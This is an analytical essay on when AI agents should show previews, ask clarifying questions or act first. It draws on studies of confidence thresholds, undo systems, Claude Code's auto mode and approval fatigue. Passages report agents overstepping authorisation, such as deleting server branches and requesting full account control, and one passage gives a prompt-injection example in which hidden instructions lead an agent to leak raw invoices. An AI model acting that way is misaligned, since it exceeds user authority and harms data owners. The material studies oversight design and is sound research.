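The tradeoff is different for a clarifying question. If answering takes effort q, asking is better than acting when (1 − p) × C > q, assuming the answer settles the matter. This formula has no catch rate because the person cannot answer "Do you mean the 9th or the 16th?" without considering the date. But the question covers only the date, while a preview could also reveal a mistake in something the system didn't ask about.

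### Why fewer previews might catch more mistakes

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed. People who favour interrupting only when the system is unsure can make a much stronger case by arguing that the rate falls as someone sees more previews, because people will read an occasional preview carefully but skim a constant stream of them.

Suppose that 90 of someone's next 100 requests are clear, and the system reads 99% of them correctly. The other ten are doubtful, and it reads 60% of those correctly. On average it will misread 4.9 requests, four of them among the doubtful ten. With an hour at stake each time and 15 seconds to read a preview, the designs compare like this:

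| Previews shown | Catch rate | Misreadings caught | Minutes saved, after reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 2.9 | 151 |
| All 100 | 13.6% | 0.7 | 15 |
| The ten doubtful ones | 60% | 2.4 | 142 |
| Ten at random | 60% | 0.3 | 15 |

If people read every preview carefully, showing all of them would be slightly better. But if frequent previews reduced the catch rate to 13.6% and rare ones kept it at 60%, showing ten would save more than nine times as much as showing 100.

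The last row shows where this case is weakest. If the system cannot tell which requests it may have misunderstood, showing ten previews prevents no more mistakes than showing 100 that people barely read.

### A system that acts above 80% confidence

Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Say It or Grab It*, applied this approach to mixed reality, in which a headset places virtual panels in the room around the wearer. Someone who is cooking could tell a recipe to follow them to the fridge, for example. Their system, ConverseMR, handles a command in four steps:

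1. The wearer pinches twice and speaks, and software transcribes the words.
2. A language model, GPT-5.2, receives the transcript with a description of the room and the recent commands. It fills in a structured record of which panel should change and how, and states its confidence in that reading.
3. If the confidence is above 80%, ConverseMR makes the change, reports in speech and text what it understood, and lets the wearer undo it.
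4. If the confidence is lower, or several readings are possible, it asks a question and changes nothing until the wearer answers.

The report in the third step accompanies a change the wearer has not approved, so it is feedback rather than a preview. Elahimanesh and colleagues chose this over asking people to confirm every command. They also wanted to avoid unwanted changes, because a misplaced panel can block the wearer's view of a real task.

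Twenty-four people gave ConverseMR 988 spoken commands. It carried out 89.6% of them without asking a question and asked about the other 10.4%. When it was confident enough not to ask, it identified the kind of change the person wanted 96.0% of the time, judged against the experimenter's notes. It did this even though the speech recogniser had transcribed only 49.1% of utterances correctly, and the language model had to infer the rest from context.

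If the 96% held for all 885 commands that passed, the system avoided 885 confirmations but confidently misread about 35 commands. Most of those mistakes were probably easy to see and reverse. That seems a good tradeoff for virtual panels, but it would be a bad one for emails.

The true number of misreadings may be higher, because the check covered only the kind of change, not every detail. For example, one participant asked the system to follow them while they were moving. It followed them only while they moved, as the words suggested, but they had also wanted it to stay with them when they stopped. Participants also reported spending more time correcting mistakes with ConverseMR than with a menu and their hands (a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3).

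The study had no version that always confirmed and none that never asked, so it cannot show how much the threshold contributed. Elahimanesh and colleagues also do not report how often the model's best guess was right when it asked. If the guess was usually right, most of the questions were unnecessary.

El Alaoui and colleagues use a similar threshold in their scene editor, but the editor's response depends on what is unclear. When the user could mean either of two objects, the editor highlights both. When the user gives a vague amount, it previews two or three possibilities, and when the intended movement is unclear, it asks for a demonstration. They have not tested the threshold separately from the rest of the system either.

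### Confident mistakes

A threshold protects people only if the system tends to be unsure when it is wrong. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the readings it rates at 80% are correct. In ConverseMR, the language model writes a confidence score for its own reading, and nothing guarantees that the score is calibrated.

The system seems to have understated its accuracy. Its stated confidence averaged 84.5%, with a median of 86%, yet 96% of the confident readings that Elahimanesh and colleagues checked matched what the person wanted. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but the scores were also bunched just above the 80% threshold, so raising the threshold to 87% would have turned about half of all commands into questions.

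A confidence threshold works only if the scores differ between correct and incorrect readings. Even perfect calibration does not guarantee this. A system that reports 95% confidence for every request and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the 5% it misreads from the rest.

Small doubts about separate details also add up. If the calendar assistant is 95% sure of each of the four details in "Cancel my meetings next Friday", and the details are independent, the chance that it has all four right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The request would pass an 80% threshold even though the assistant will get something wrong almost one time in five. If the model gives a single score for the whole request, the designer cannot tell whether that score reflects the combined doubt.

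Details that the model never considers are a harder problem. An assistant that doesn't consider recurring meetings cannot be unsure about them, because its confidence reflects only the alternatives it did consider. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests of unstated requirements, even the best model passed fewer than half of the scenarios. Su and Cardie found that models often recognise an ambiguity when asked, but otherwise answer straight away. This suggests that having the model list the open details before it rates its confidence could partly solve the problem.

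When a gap is indeterminate, as with the organiser who has never considered ending the weekly meeting, there is no answer for the system to guess, so p has no definite value.

Finally, a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the stakes. By the rule for questions, 80% is the right cut-off only when a wrong action is five times as bad as a question. That may be about right for a panel that someone can move in a few seconds. If a question takes half a minute and a wrong action wastes an hour, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99% sure.

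Defenders of thresholds can accept most of these points and use more than the model's confidence to decide when to interrupt. A designer can usually tell in advance which actions are hard to reverse, and the system could interrupt before those however sure the model is. Even with 99% accuracy, a 15-second preview that catches 13.6% of mistakes saves time on average if each mistake wastes more than about three hours. The system could also interrupt whenever a setting has no basis in the person's words, like the entries marked "Assumed" in the calendar form. But each rule adds interruptions, and with enough rules the system would show its interpretation almost every time.

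### A benchmark with imperfect requests

Most tests of AI agents assume that users say exactly what they want. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark in which users often don't. It adapts tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, where agents' tools can change the state of the simulated service.

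For each task, software records what the user really wants as a list of conditions, such as a price limit. A language model then writes a request that misrepresents those wishes. There are 11 types of fault, grouped into four families (intention, premise, parameter and expression). For example, a request may leave out a requirement, substitute a wrong fact, or phrase something indirectly.

A model told to write a flawed request may write a good one, so Zhang and colleagues check each request in three ways. Two models compare the request with the true intent and must agree on what changed. Software checks that the wording includes or withholds the relevant values. The benchmark then carries out both the true intent and the intent the request expresses, and compares the results. A missing requirement should normally allow more solutions, and a wrong fact should change the outcome, but roundabout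 wording should make no difference.

The agent can ask a simulated user for clarification, but the user's patience is limited. Each question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. When too little patience is left for another question, the agent has to finish with what it knows. The user may also change their mind during the conversation without fully saying so, sometimes because the agent's question made them reconsider.

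The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed with some of the methods, averaged over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Method | WebShop | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Just Ask | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Belief Graph | 45.6% | 62.3% | 51.1% |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 53.2% | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| BED-LLM | 56.0% | 70.2% | 59.0% |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 58.0% | 71.4% | 59.5% |

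Plain asking added about two percentage points in the shop and almost 18 in retail service. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarification is worth more when a misunderstanding has greater consequences, which fits the view that systems should ask questions when the stakes are high. But the tasks also differ in other ways. The agent's questions were better aimed in retail, where plain asking scored 59 out of 100 for targeting something the user wanted but had not yet conveyed, compared with 36 in the shop.

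Poorly chosen questions can be worse than none. In the shop, agents using Belief Graph completed fewer tasks than agents that never asked. Their questions used up some of the user's patience but recovered only 14% of the details missing from the request, while plain asking recovered 34%.

BED-LLM uses a statistical method to choose the questions that should yield the most useful information. It did slightly better than plain asking in all three settings, although the airline results varied so much between runs that small differences there mean little. Calibrate-Then-Act is closer to the expected-cost rule because it accounts for the cost of finding out more. It did worse than plain asking in two of the three settings, and in the shop it used up more of the user's patience. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt both methods to their benchmark, so the results may not show them at their best. Still,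 giving an agent a reason to limit its questions does not ensure that it will ask fewer or better ones.

The results also support the claim that systems can often succeed without asking. In the shop, agents using plain asking succeeded on 31% of tasks without drawing out everything the user had left unsaid, and on only 19% after drawing it all out. The agents that did best overall used the Self-Evolving Playbook to carry lessons from one task to the next. They relied more on recovering what users meant, and their advantage over agents that never asked grew when Zhang and colleagues planted several faults in the same request.

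Asking helped with all five underlying models tested, so the benefit does not depend on one model's weaknesses. But the users were simulated, and the researchers set the penalty for asking a question. The benchmark also compares agents that ask with agents that don't, but compares neither with a system that always shows a preview.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 real conversations from a commercial agent platform. Of the conversations on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user said and what they wanted. These conversations took more tool calls and received lower ratings.

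This weakens the assumption that nearly all requests are clear, but it is uncertain by how much. The sample contained only multi-turn conversations, which probably involve more confusion than single requests, and an agent can still interpret a badly worded request correctly. If systems did misread 23.7% of requests, the expected-cost rule would favour previews even at a catch rate of 13.6%. If each misreading wasted an hour, a preview would save about 1.9 minutes on average.

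### Developers' written rules

The companies that train models also decide how readily those models ask questions. OpenAI publishes and keeps revising the *Model Spec* (2025), a document about how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. In a post about a later version, OpenAI said models should work to understand the user's goals and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

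"When necessary" doesn't specify how much doubt justifies a question. Under the expected-cost rule, a question would be necessary when a wrong guess would probably cause the person more trouble than answering. But a model would have to estimate both amounts of trouble, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had asked too rarely. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing the rules gives people something concrete to examine and question, and this difficulty limits that benefit.

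The update of 18 August 2026 addresses a different source of misunderstanding. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, someone might ask an assistant to cancel Friday's budget meeting when the meeting is on Thursday. The request is unambiguous, so a system that checks only for ambiguous wording would not ask about it. The update also adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which seems relevant to requests that a system can only partly carry out, such as the one with the apology that the calendar service cannot deliver.

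These rules do not determine how a particular product behaves. OpenAI explains that most of the Model Spec consists of guidelines that developers and users can override. One company could therefore build a calendar assistant that never asks, and another could use the same model to build one that asks about every recurring meeting.

Anthropic's rule for automatic approvals in Claude Code depends on what the user has authorised, not on how sure the agent is. When the agent set out to delete branches from the shared server, it may have been 99% sure that the user wanted them gone, which would have been enough under an 80% threshold. Anthropic's rule did not allow the deletion, because the user had never said that "old branches" included the ones on the server.

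## The case for acting first

Previews, clarifying questions and confidence thresholds are all ways to settle what a person meant before the system acts. People who would rather let the system act first disagree about how to deal with its mistakes. Some rely on an undo command and others on automated checks. A few interface designers want AI systems to work so smoothly that people stop paying attention to them.

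### Judging the finished result

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make an early case for letting language models act first. They note that people usually check the code or command a model proposes before it runs, even though code is notoriously hard to understand. They prefer *post-facto validation*, in which people judge the result after the model acts, and compare it to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe.

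In the calendar case, a person who finds the 9th empty and the 16th still full can see at once that the assistant picked the wrong Friday, without having to read a tool call or imagine the effect of a sentence. Faults can also stand out in a finished result, as the empty cells did in Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet. And by the expected-cost rule, most previews aren't worth reading when undo is quick and complete.

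Patil and colleagues pair undo with *damage confinement*, which limits what the system can do where no undo exists. For example, a user might let a model read their email but not send any. How much to allow depends on how much risk the user will accept. They might tolerate an occasional pizza going to the wrong address but deny the model access to their bank account.

GoEX, the prototype, has two ways to undo an action:

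- **Reversal.** A model writes a second command that should cancel the first. For files and databases, GoEX can test the pair on a copy or a small mock-up before relying on it.
- **Versioning.** GoEX saves the earlier state of the files, or holds a database change open until the user accepts it. This gives a firmer guarantee but takes more storage or slows other users down.

A reversal can be subtly wrong. Deleting a Slack message reverses sending one, but the delete command may also require the number of messages to remove. GoEX records whether each reversal worked, which should keep a model from making the same mistake twice. Developers who need more certainty can supply pairs of commands they have checked themselves.

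### Undo in later systems

More recent systems give undo a larger role. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans a task and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of what the system has done.

Undoing the effects may not be enough if the assistant keeps its mistaken interpretation. Someone could restore the meetings on the 9th, ask the assistant to try again, and have it cancel them again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always roll back by cutting off the later part, from the outside world, which it can roll back only partly. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so the agent can try something different.

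In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) give an example similar to the calendar case. Someone postpones a project briefing by a day, so the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must not. Their system, TaskVM, displays what the user wants, what must stay the same, and what the applications currently show. It also labels each action as reversible, compensatable (another action can offset it) or irreversible. A mistaken notice is compensatable because the system can send a correction.

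TaskVM previews a rollback before carrying it out, showing which steps it would restore and which effects it cannot automatically compensate for. Yang and colleagues want to avoid giving users the illusion that they can undo everything.

In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two other agents, which had no command for this, failed in all eight of their combined trials. Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise recorded runs, once with TaskVM and once through a chat interface. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, compared with two in the chat interface. People trusted the agent more with TaskVM (5.5 out of 7, against 4.4), but their interventions had succeeded by the end of the task in 18 of 35 cases with each interface. Because the runs were recordings, the study doesn't measure how often rollback would repair real damage. The results suggest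 that an undo button can raise people's trust without making them better at correcting the agent.

Most systems don't have a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over time, found one of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a mechanism that undoes effects outside the agent.

### What undo can reach

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the person must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it.

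Suppose the assistant cancels the meetings on 9 October and the person, who meant the 16th, finds out an hour later.

| Effect | Can undo reach it? |
|---|---|
| A deleted entry in the person's own calendar | Yes, if the software kept a copy |
| A meeting room that the cancellation released | Only if nobody else has booked it |
| A notice still waiting to go out | Yes |
| A notice that someone has read | No, though a second message can correct it |
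| Another appointment that a participant made for the free hour | No |

Services could make more of these effects reversible. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that developers write an undo routine for each operation their service offers, and that the service report any limits on undoing it, such as a deadline. When one operation triggers others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole. For example, if cancelling an event deletes it from a calendar that keeps deleted events for 30 days, and also sends a message that the mail service holds for 30 seconds, the person has 30 seconds to undo the whole cancellation.

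It can be hard to decide whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi class a message meant for outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it. But if a change notifies people only as a side effect, they consider whether the change itself can be reversed. An email that the assistant writes to the 14 participants would count as irreversible, while a calendar change that automatically notifies them might not, although the participants learn the same thing either way. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. They drafted their ratings of 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft.

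Undo can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files, restoring the saved version of a file erased every edit made since. A more careful method removed only the agent's change, but when a later edit was on the same line, it left the file unchanged. Similarly, someone who restored Wednesday's calendar on Thursday could lose a meeting a colleague had added in between.

Defenders of undo can reply that few actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made those judgements, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files. The figure also counts single calls, and one irreversible call can make a whole task irreversible. Cancelling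 a day's meetings might take a dozen calls, of which only the one that sends the emails can't be undone.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

An undo command helps only if the person knows that something went wrong. Someone who meant the 16th will probably notice that the 9th is empty. But if the assistant picked the right Friday and deleted the whole series, that week looks right, and the other missing meetings are in weeks the person has no reason to check. They may find out only when nobody turns up to the team meeting a week later.

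Other people and programs may rely on a mistake before the user corrects it. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake can cascade when an agent drifts from the user's goal, because agents act fast and across many systems. If an agent cancels a weekly meeting by mistake, for example, a room-booking program might give the slot to another team, and restoring the series would not get it back.

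Patil and colleagues concede that the finished product is not always the best thing to check. They contrast the cake with an audit report, for which checking the process may be better. A polished report can look the same whether or not the auditor examined the right invoices.

They also suggest that services offer a "dry run", which shows the result of an action without making it final. This is a preview, and their method of holding a database change open is effectively one too. Both let people judge a finished result without changing the original. A calendar assistant that drafted its changes and held the emails would also avoid most irreversible effects, but the person would still have to look through the draft to find the missing series.

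### Automated checks instead of approval

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file edit and command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode, in which a second model screens the agent's actions. Anthropic presented this as a middle path between approving every action individually and turning off permission checks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had already chosen a different default. An update on 22 October announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. Anthropic notes that the article's data comes only from Claude Code, so there is less evidence for extending auto mode to other kinds of work.

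Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Developers who use permission prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and its data suggest that they approve nearly every request and miss most dangerous commands. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was more than twice as common under manual approval as under auto mode. Auto mode also lets the agent work for hours without waiting for anyone. Business customers who use it complete about 25% more proposed code changes, although they may already have been more productive before they chose it.

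Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on) rather than rely on automated checks alone.

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, not approving every action. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving actions to monitoring the work. Monitoring can work for a coding task that lasts 40 minutes, but a calendar assistant might finish in two seconds, before anyone could interrupt.

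### Harmless-looking misreadings

Anthropic designed the check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A check for danger, like PegasusAI Studio's rules for approval prompts, isn't designed to stop an ordinary edit based on a misreading. For example, someone might ask for a shorter summary of a report, and the agent might shorten the report itself.

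Anthropic also says that auto mode checks whether actions fit what the user intended. In one internal case, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and auto mode caught Claude trying to assign a role with full control of the account. A check for danger can therefore catch some misreadings too, but in this case the action went far beyond anything the request could mean.

The calendar request is harder because "next Friday" could mean 9 or 16 October. A second model that compared the request with the cancellation would find either date equally reasonable. It could rule out Thursday, but to choose between the two Fridays it would need information the request doesn't contain, such as a train ticket for the 16th or an answer from the person.

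Companies that use auto mode partly make up for this by having people review the finished work. At Adobe, for example, agents build and check web pages on their own, then engineers receive the results as *pull requests*, proposed changes that take effect only when someone accepts them. The automated check guards against damage while the agents work, and the engineer can look for misunderstandings afterward. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on the pull request, which is a preview of the finished change. An assistant that sends emails as it works gives people no chance to review them first.

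### AI as background infrastructure

Some interface designers propose, more radically, that people shouldn't have to supervise AI systems at all. They hope AI will become as easy to ignore as the network that carries a video call. They dislike chatbots, which demand constant instructions, and want AI to connect people with each other in the background.

They argue that calendars, web pages and forms look much the same for everyone because it used to cost too much to adapt them to each person. If AI becomes cheap, fast and fairly reliable, software could translate between people who each work in their own way. One person might ask to have important meetings before meals, and another to see people only during certain weeks. The software would find a time that suits both, without either of them filling in a form. A website's owner could likewise describe what the site should convey, and software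 would build a different page for each visitor.

On this view, showing people every interpretation would bring back the work the technology was meant to remove. People don't want to approve each correction a network makes to a garbled signal.

The designers expect people to keep refining the result as it takes shape, with the AI system doing most of the construction and people providing the initial idea and the finishing touches. For example, while software is turning a conversation into an article, someone might say "keep that private" and carry on talking. The designers also want people to be able to switch the adaptations off easily. People would still correct the system, but by working with the result instead of inspecting an interpretation first.

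The comparison with a network is weakest when software has to interpret a request. The right correction to a garbled signal is the signal the sender transmitted, and a machine can test for errors without knowing what the message means. "Important meetings before meals" has no comparable right answer, because the software has to decide which meetings are important and can't confirm from the wording that it decided correctly.

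People can refine only what they can see. A person can ask for another time if the software proposes a bad one. But if it treats a junior colleague's request as unimportant and never proposes a time, the person has nothing to refine, and the colleague may think they are being ignored. DALL·E 3's users had a similar difficulty with rewritten prompts.

Personalised pages would make such assumptions even harder to discover. Suppose a shop's owner mentions that customers cannot return sale items, and a visitor has chosen minimal pages in their settings. The software might drop the warning as clutter. The owner never sees that version of the page, and the visitor never sees the owner's description. On an ordinary website, another customer could point out the missing warning, but here the next customer's page may include it.

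## Do people check what they are shown?

A preview prevents a mistake only if somebody reads it. Designers who want systems to show every interpretation assume that people will read the previews. Those who want systems to interrupt only when unsure expect people to pay less attention as they see more previews, and those who want systems to act first doubt that people read much of what they approve. In the expected-cost rule, their disagreement is about d, the share of misreadings that a person catches in a preview.

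Older research on permission screens and security warnings suggests that people often don't check what they are shown. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), few people notice or understand the permissions that software requests when they install it, and people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looks like others they have seen. People also become less attentive to warnings that are repeated (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Psychologists call this *habituation*. With AI agents, the usual term is *approval fatigue*, the decline of attention when a system asks people to approve many actions in a row.

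### Approval rates in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of prompts for single actions. Anthropic takes this to mean that many people click through prompts by reflex but look harder at plans.

The approval rates alone don't show that people check plans more carefully than commands, because equal care could produce both figures. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so someone who read every one carefully might also approve 97%. A plan contains many more choices than a single command and may deserve rejection more often.

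Users may also reject a plan without having spotted a misreading. They may prefer another method, or realise while reading the plan that they forgot to ask for something. The second case would still be a reason to show plans, although the user would be correcting their own omission rather than the system's mistake.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 62% had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn prompts off despite the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them per session.

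Salerno and colleagues warn that people may repeatedly approve what they are shown because they are tired or under pressure to deliver work, so a system that learns from these approvals could learn to do things the user never wanted.

### A planted dangerous command

To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

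Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Claude Code's automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. The two overlapped heavily:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

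Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized where in a session the commands appeared. If it didn't, testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed in other ways from those who saw few.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, however. About 83% of testers missed the command even early in the session, before many prompts had tired them. Eliminating fatigue entirely might only bring the catch rate back to 17%.

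The test has other limits. Anthropic published it to justify making automated checks the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Each tester was shown only one planted command, so the result can't show whether the 143 were consistently careful or just happened to be paying attention at that moment.

It also measured whether people notice danger, which is a different task from noticing a misreading. A command that wipes a disk looks alarming to any programmer who reads it. A wrong date such as "Friday 9 October" doesn't look alarming, but the person who meant the 16th has a good chance of seeing the mistake. The 13.6% figure is therefore a reason for concern about d, but it can't be used as an estimate of d.

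Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 or more, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of automatically checked sessions.

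These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall. Users also chose their own settings, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. A model from the company selling the product did the grading, apparently without human graders to check it against. The comparison is still useful because it involves real projects, where people had something to lose.

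Anthropic's figures describe typical users. In its March article, Anthropic conceded that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, because the check missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent overstepped.

### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

People who carefully check one part of an agent's work may not check other parts as closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, the share was 67%, which is not significantly different.

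Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

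The developers did report stepping in, mostly for reasons that an approval prompt doesn't address. About 65% had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Many noticed such problems by watching the agent's output as it worked. These are self-reports from people who volunteered for a survey, so the percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

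### An experiment with plans

If people examine plans more closely than prompts, they should be able to find a plan's faults. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether they can, with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones.

The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into one action in a simulated environment. He and colleagues divided participants into four groups. One watched the agent do everything. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the agent then carried it out alone. A third couldn't change the plan but approved or corrected each action as it came up. The last group could do both.

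Everyone worked through the same six tasks. Three began with a faulty plan and three with a good one. The table gives the share of people in each group whose task ended with the right result.

| Task | Initial plan | Automatic | Edit the plan | Supervise the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Faulty | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
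| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan reliably improved results on the currency task and worsened them on the alarm task. Supervising the actions reliably improved results only on the trip task. The other differences between groups were too small or inconsistent to be strong evidence of an effect, so the experiment did not support the prediction that involving people would improve results overall.

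In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step in two, but roughly nine in ten of them did not end up with the right result. Those who could only supervise the actions never succeeded, because the missing transaction never came up for them to approve or reject.

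In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People supervising the agent's actions could see and correct this choice, but more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong result.

Editing made plans worse when they were already good. The alarm plan started with the top score of 5 out of 5, but fell to an average of 4.3 among people who could edit it but not supervise what the agent did next. People used the editing buttons most often to delete steps. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed, and people who felt that way may have deleted details the agent needed.

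He and colleagues also asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. People in the two groups that could not edit the plan apparently could hardly tell faulty plans from good ones. Depending on the group and the task, 79% to 97% trusted the faulty plans and 81% to 97% trusted the good ones.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. A "faulty" plan could still work, and the credit card plan worked 78% of the time without any help, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a better test because it failed every time nobody edited it, and at least 80% of people in those two groups still trusted it.

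He and colleagues suggest that the plans were persuasive because they were neatly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Many people looked at the plans and still could not see what was wrong. Simple inattention does not explain this, since 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. Neither does approval fatigue, since each person saw only six plans.

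The faults were partly technical. To spot the fault in the currency plan, people had to remember from a tutorial that each step could produce only one action. A wrong date in their own calendar would be easier to notice. But participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result, an incentive that most people checking a calendar don't have.

Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident. It did not make them any better at judging when to trust the agent, though lower confidence would be useful if it appeared when the agent was wrong.

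### How a plan differs from an approval prompt

The results of He et al. give reason to doubt that the 39% rejection rate shows people check plans well. But plans differ from approval prompts in at least four ways that could affect how carefully people read them, and researchers have tested some of these differences more than others.

The most obvious is frequency, since a user may see one plan per task but dozens of prompts. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that frequency matters, though the test has the limits already described.

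Timing may also matter. People see a plan before the work begins, while they are still thinking about what they asked for, whereas a prompt often interrupts them while they are doing something else. Following the agent's actions as they happen is also hard. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between a panel with the agent's written plan and another with its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described drafting plans with their agents to settle requirements before the work started. Neither study showed people the same information both before and during the work, so the effect of timing alone remains untested.

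The effect of a prompt's wording has been better tested. Many approval prompts show a command, and one such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine even though it can run any code in the file. Hossain and colleagues studied a subtler version of this problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt looks wrong.

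Each of 80 volunteers received one of four versions of the prompt and judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
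| The same facts, with a sentence on what the action would do overall | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Between the first version and the last, unsafe approvals fell by more than half and the time per decision doubled, adding 17 seconds. By the expected-cost rule, the extra time would be worth spending if a wrong action wasted an hour and more than about 1.5% of actions were wrong. This estimate ignores the few extra safe actions that people refused.

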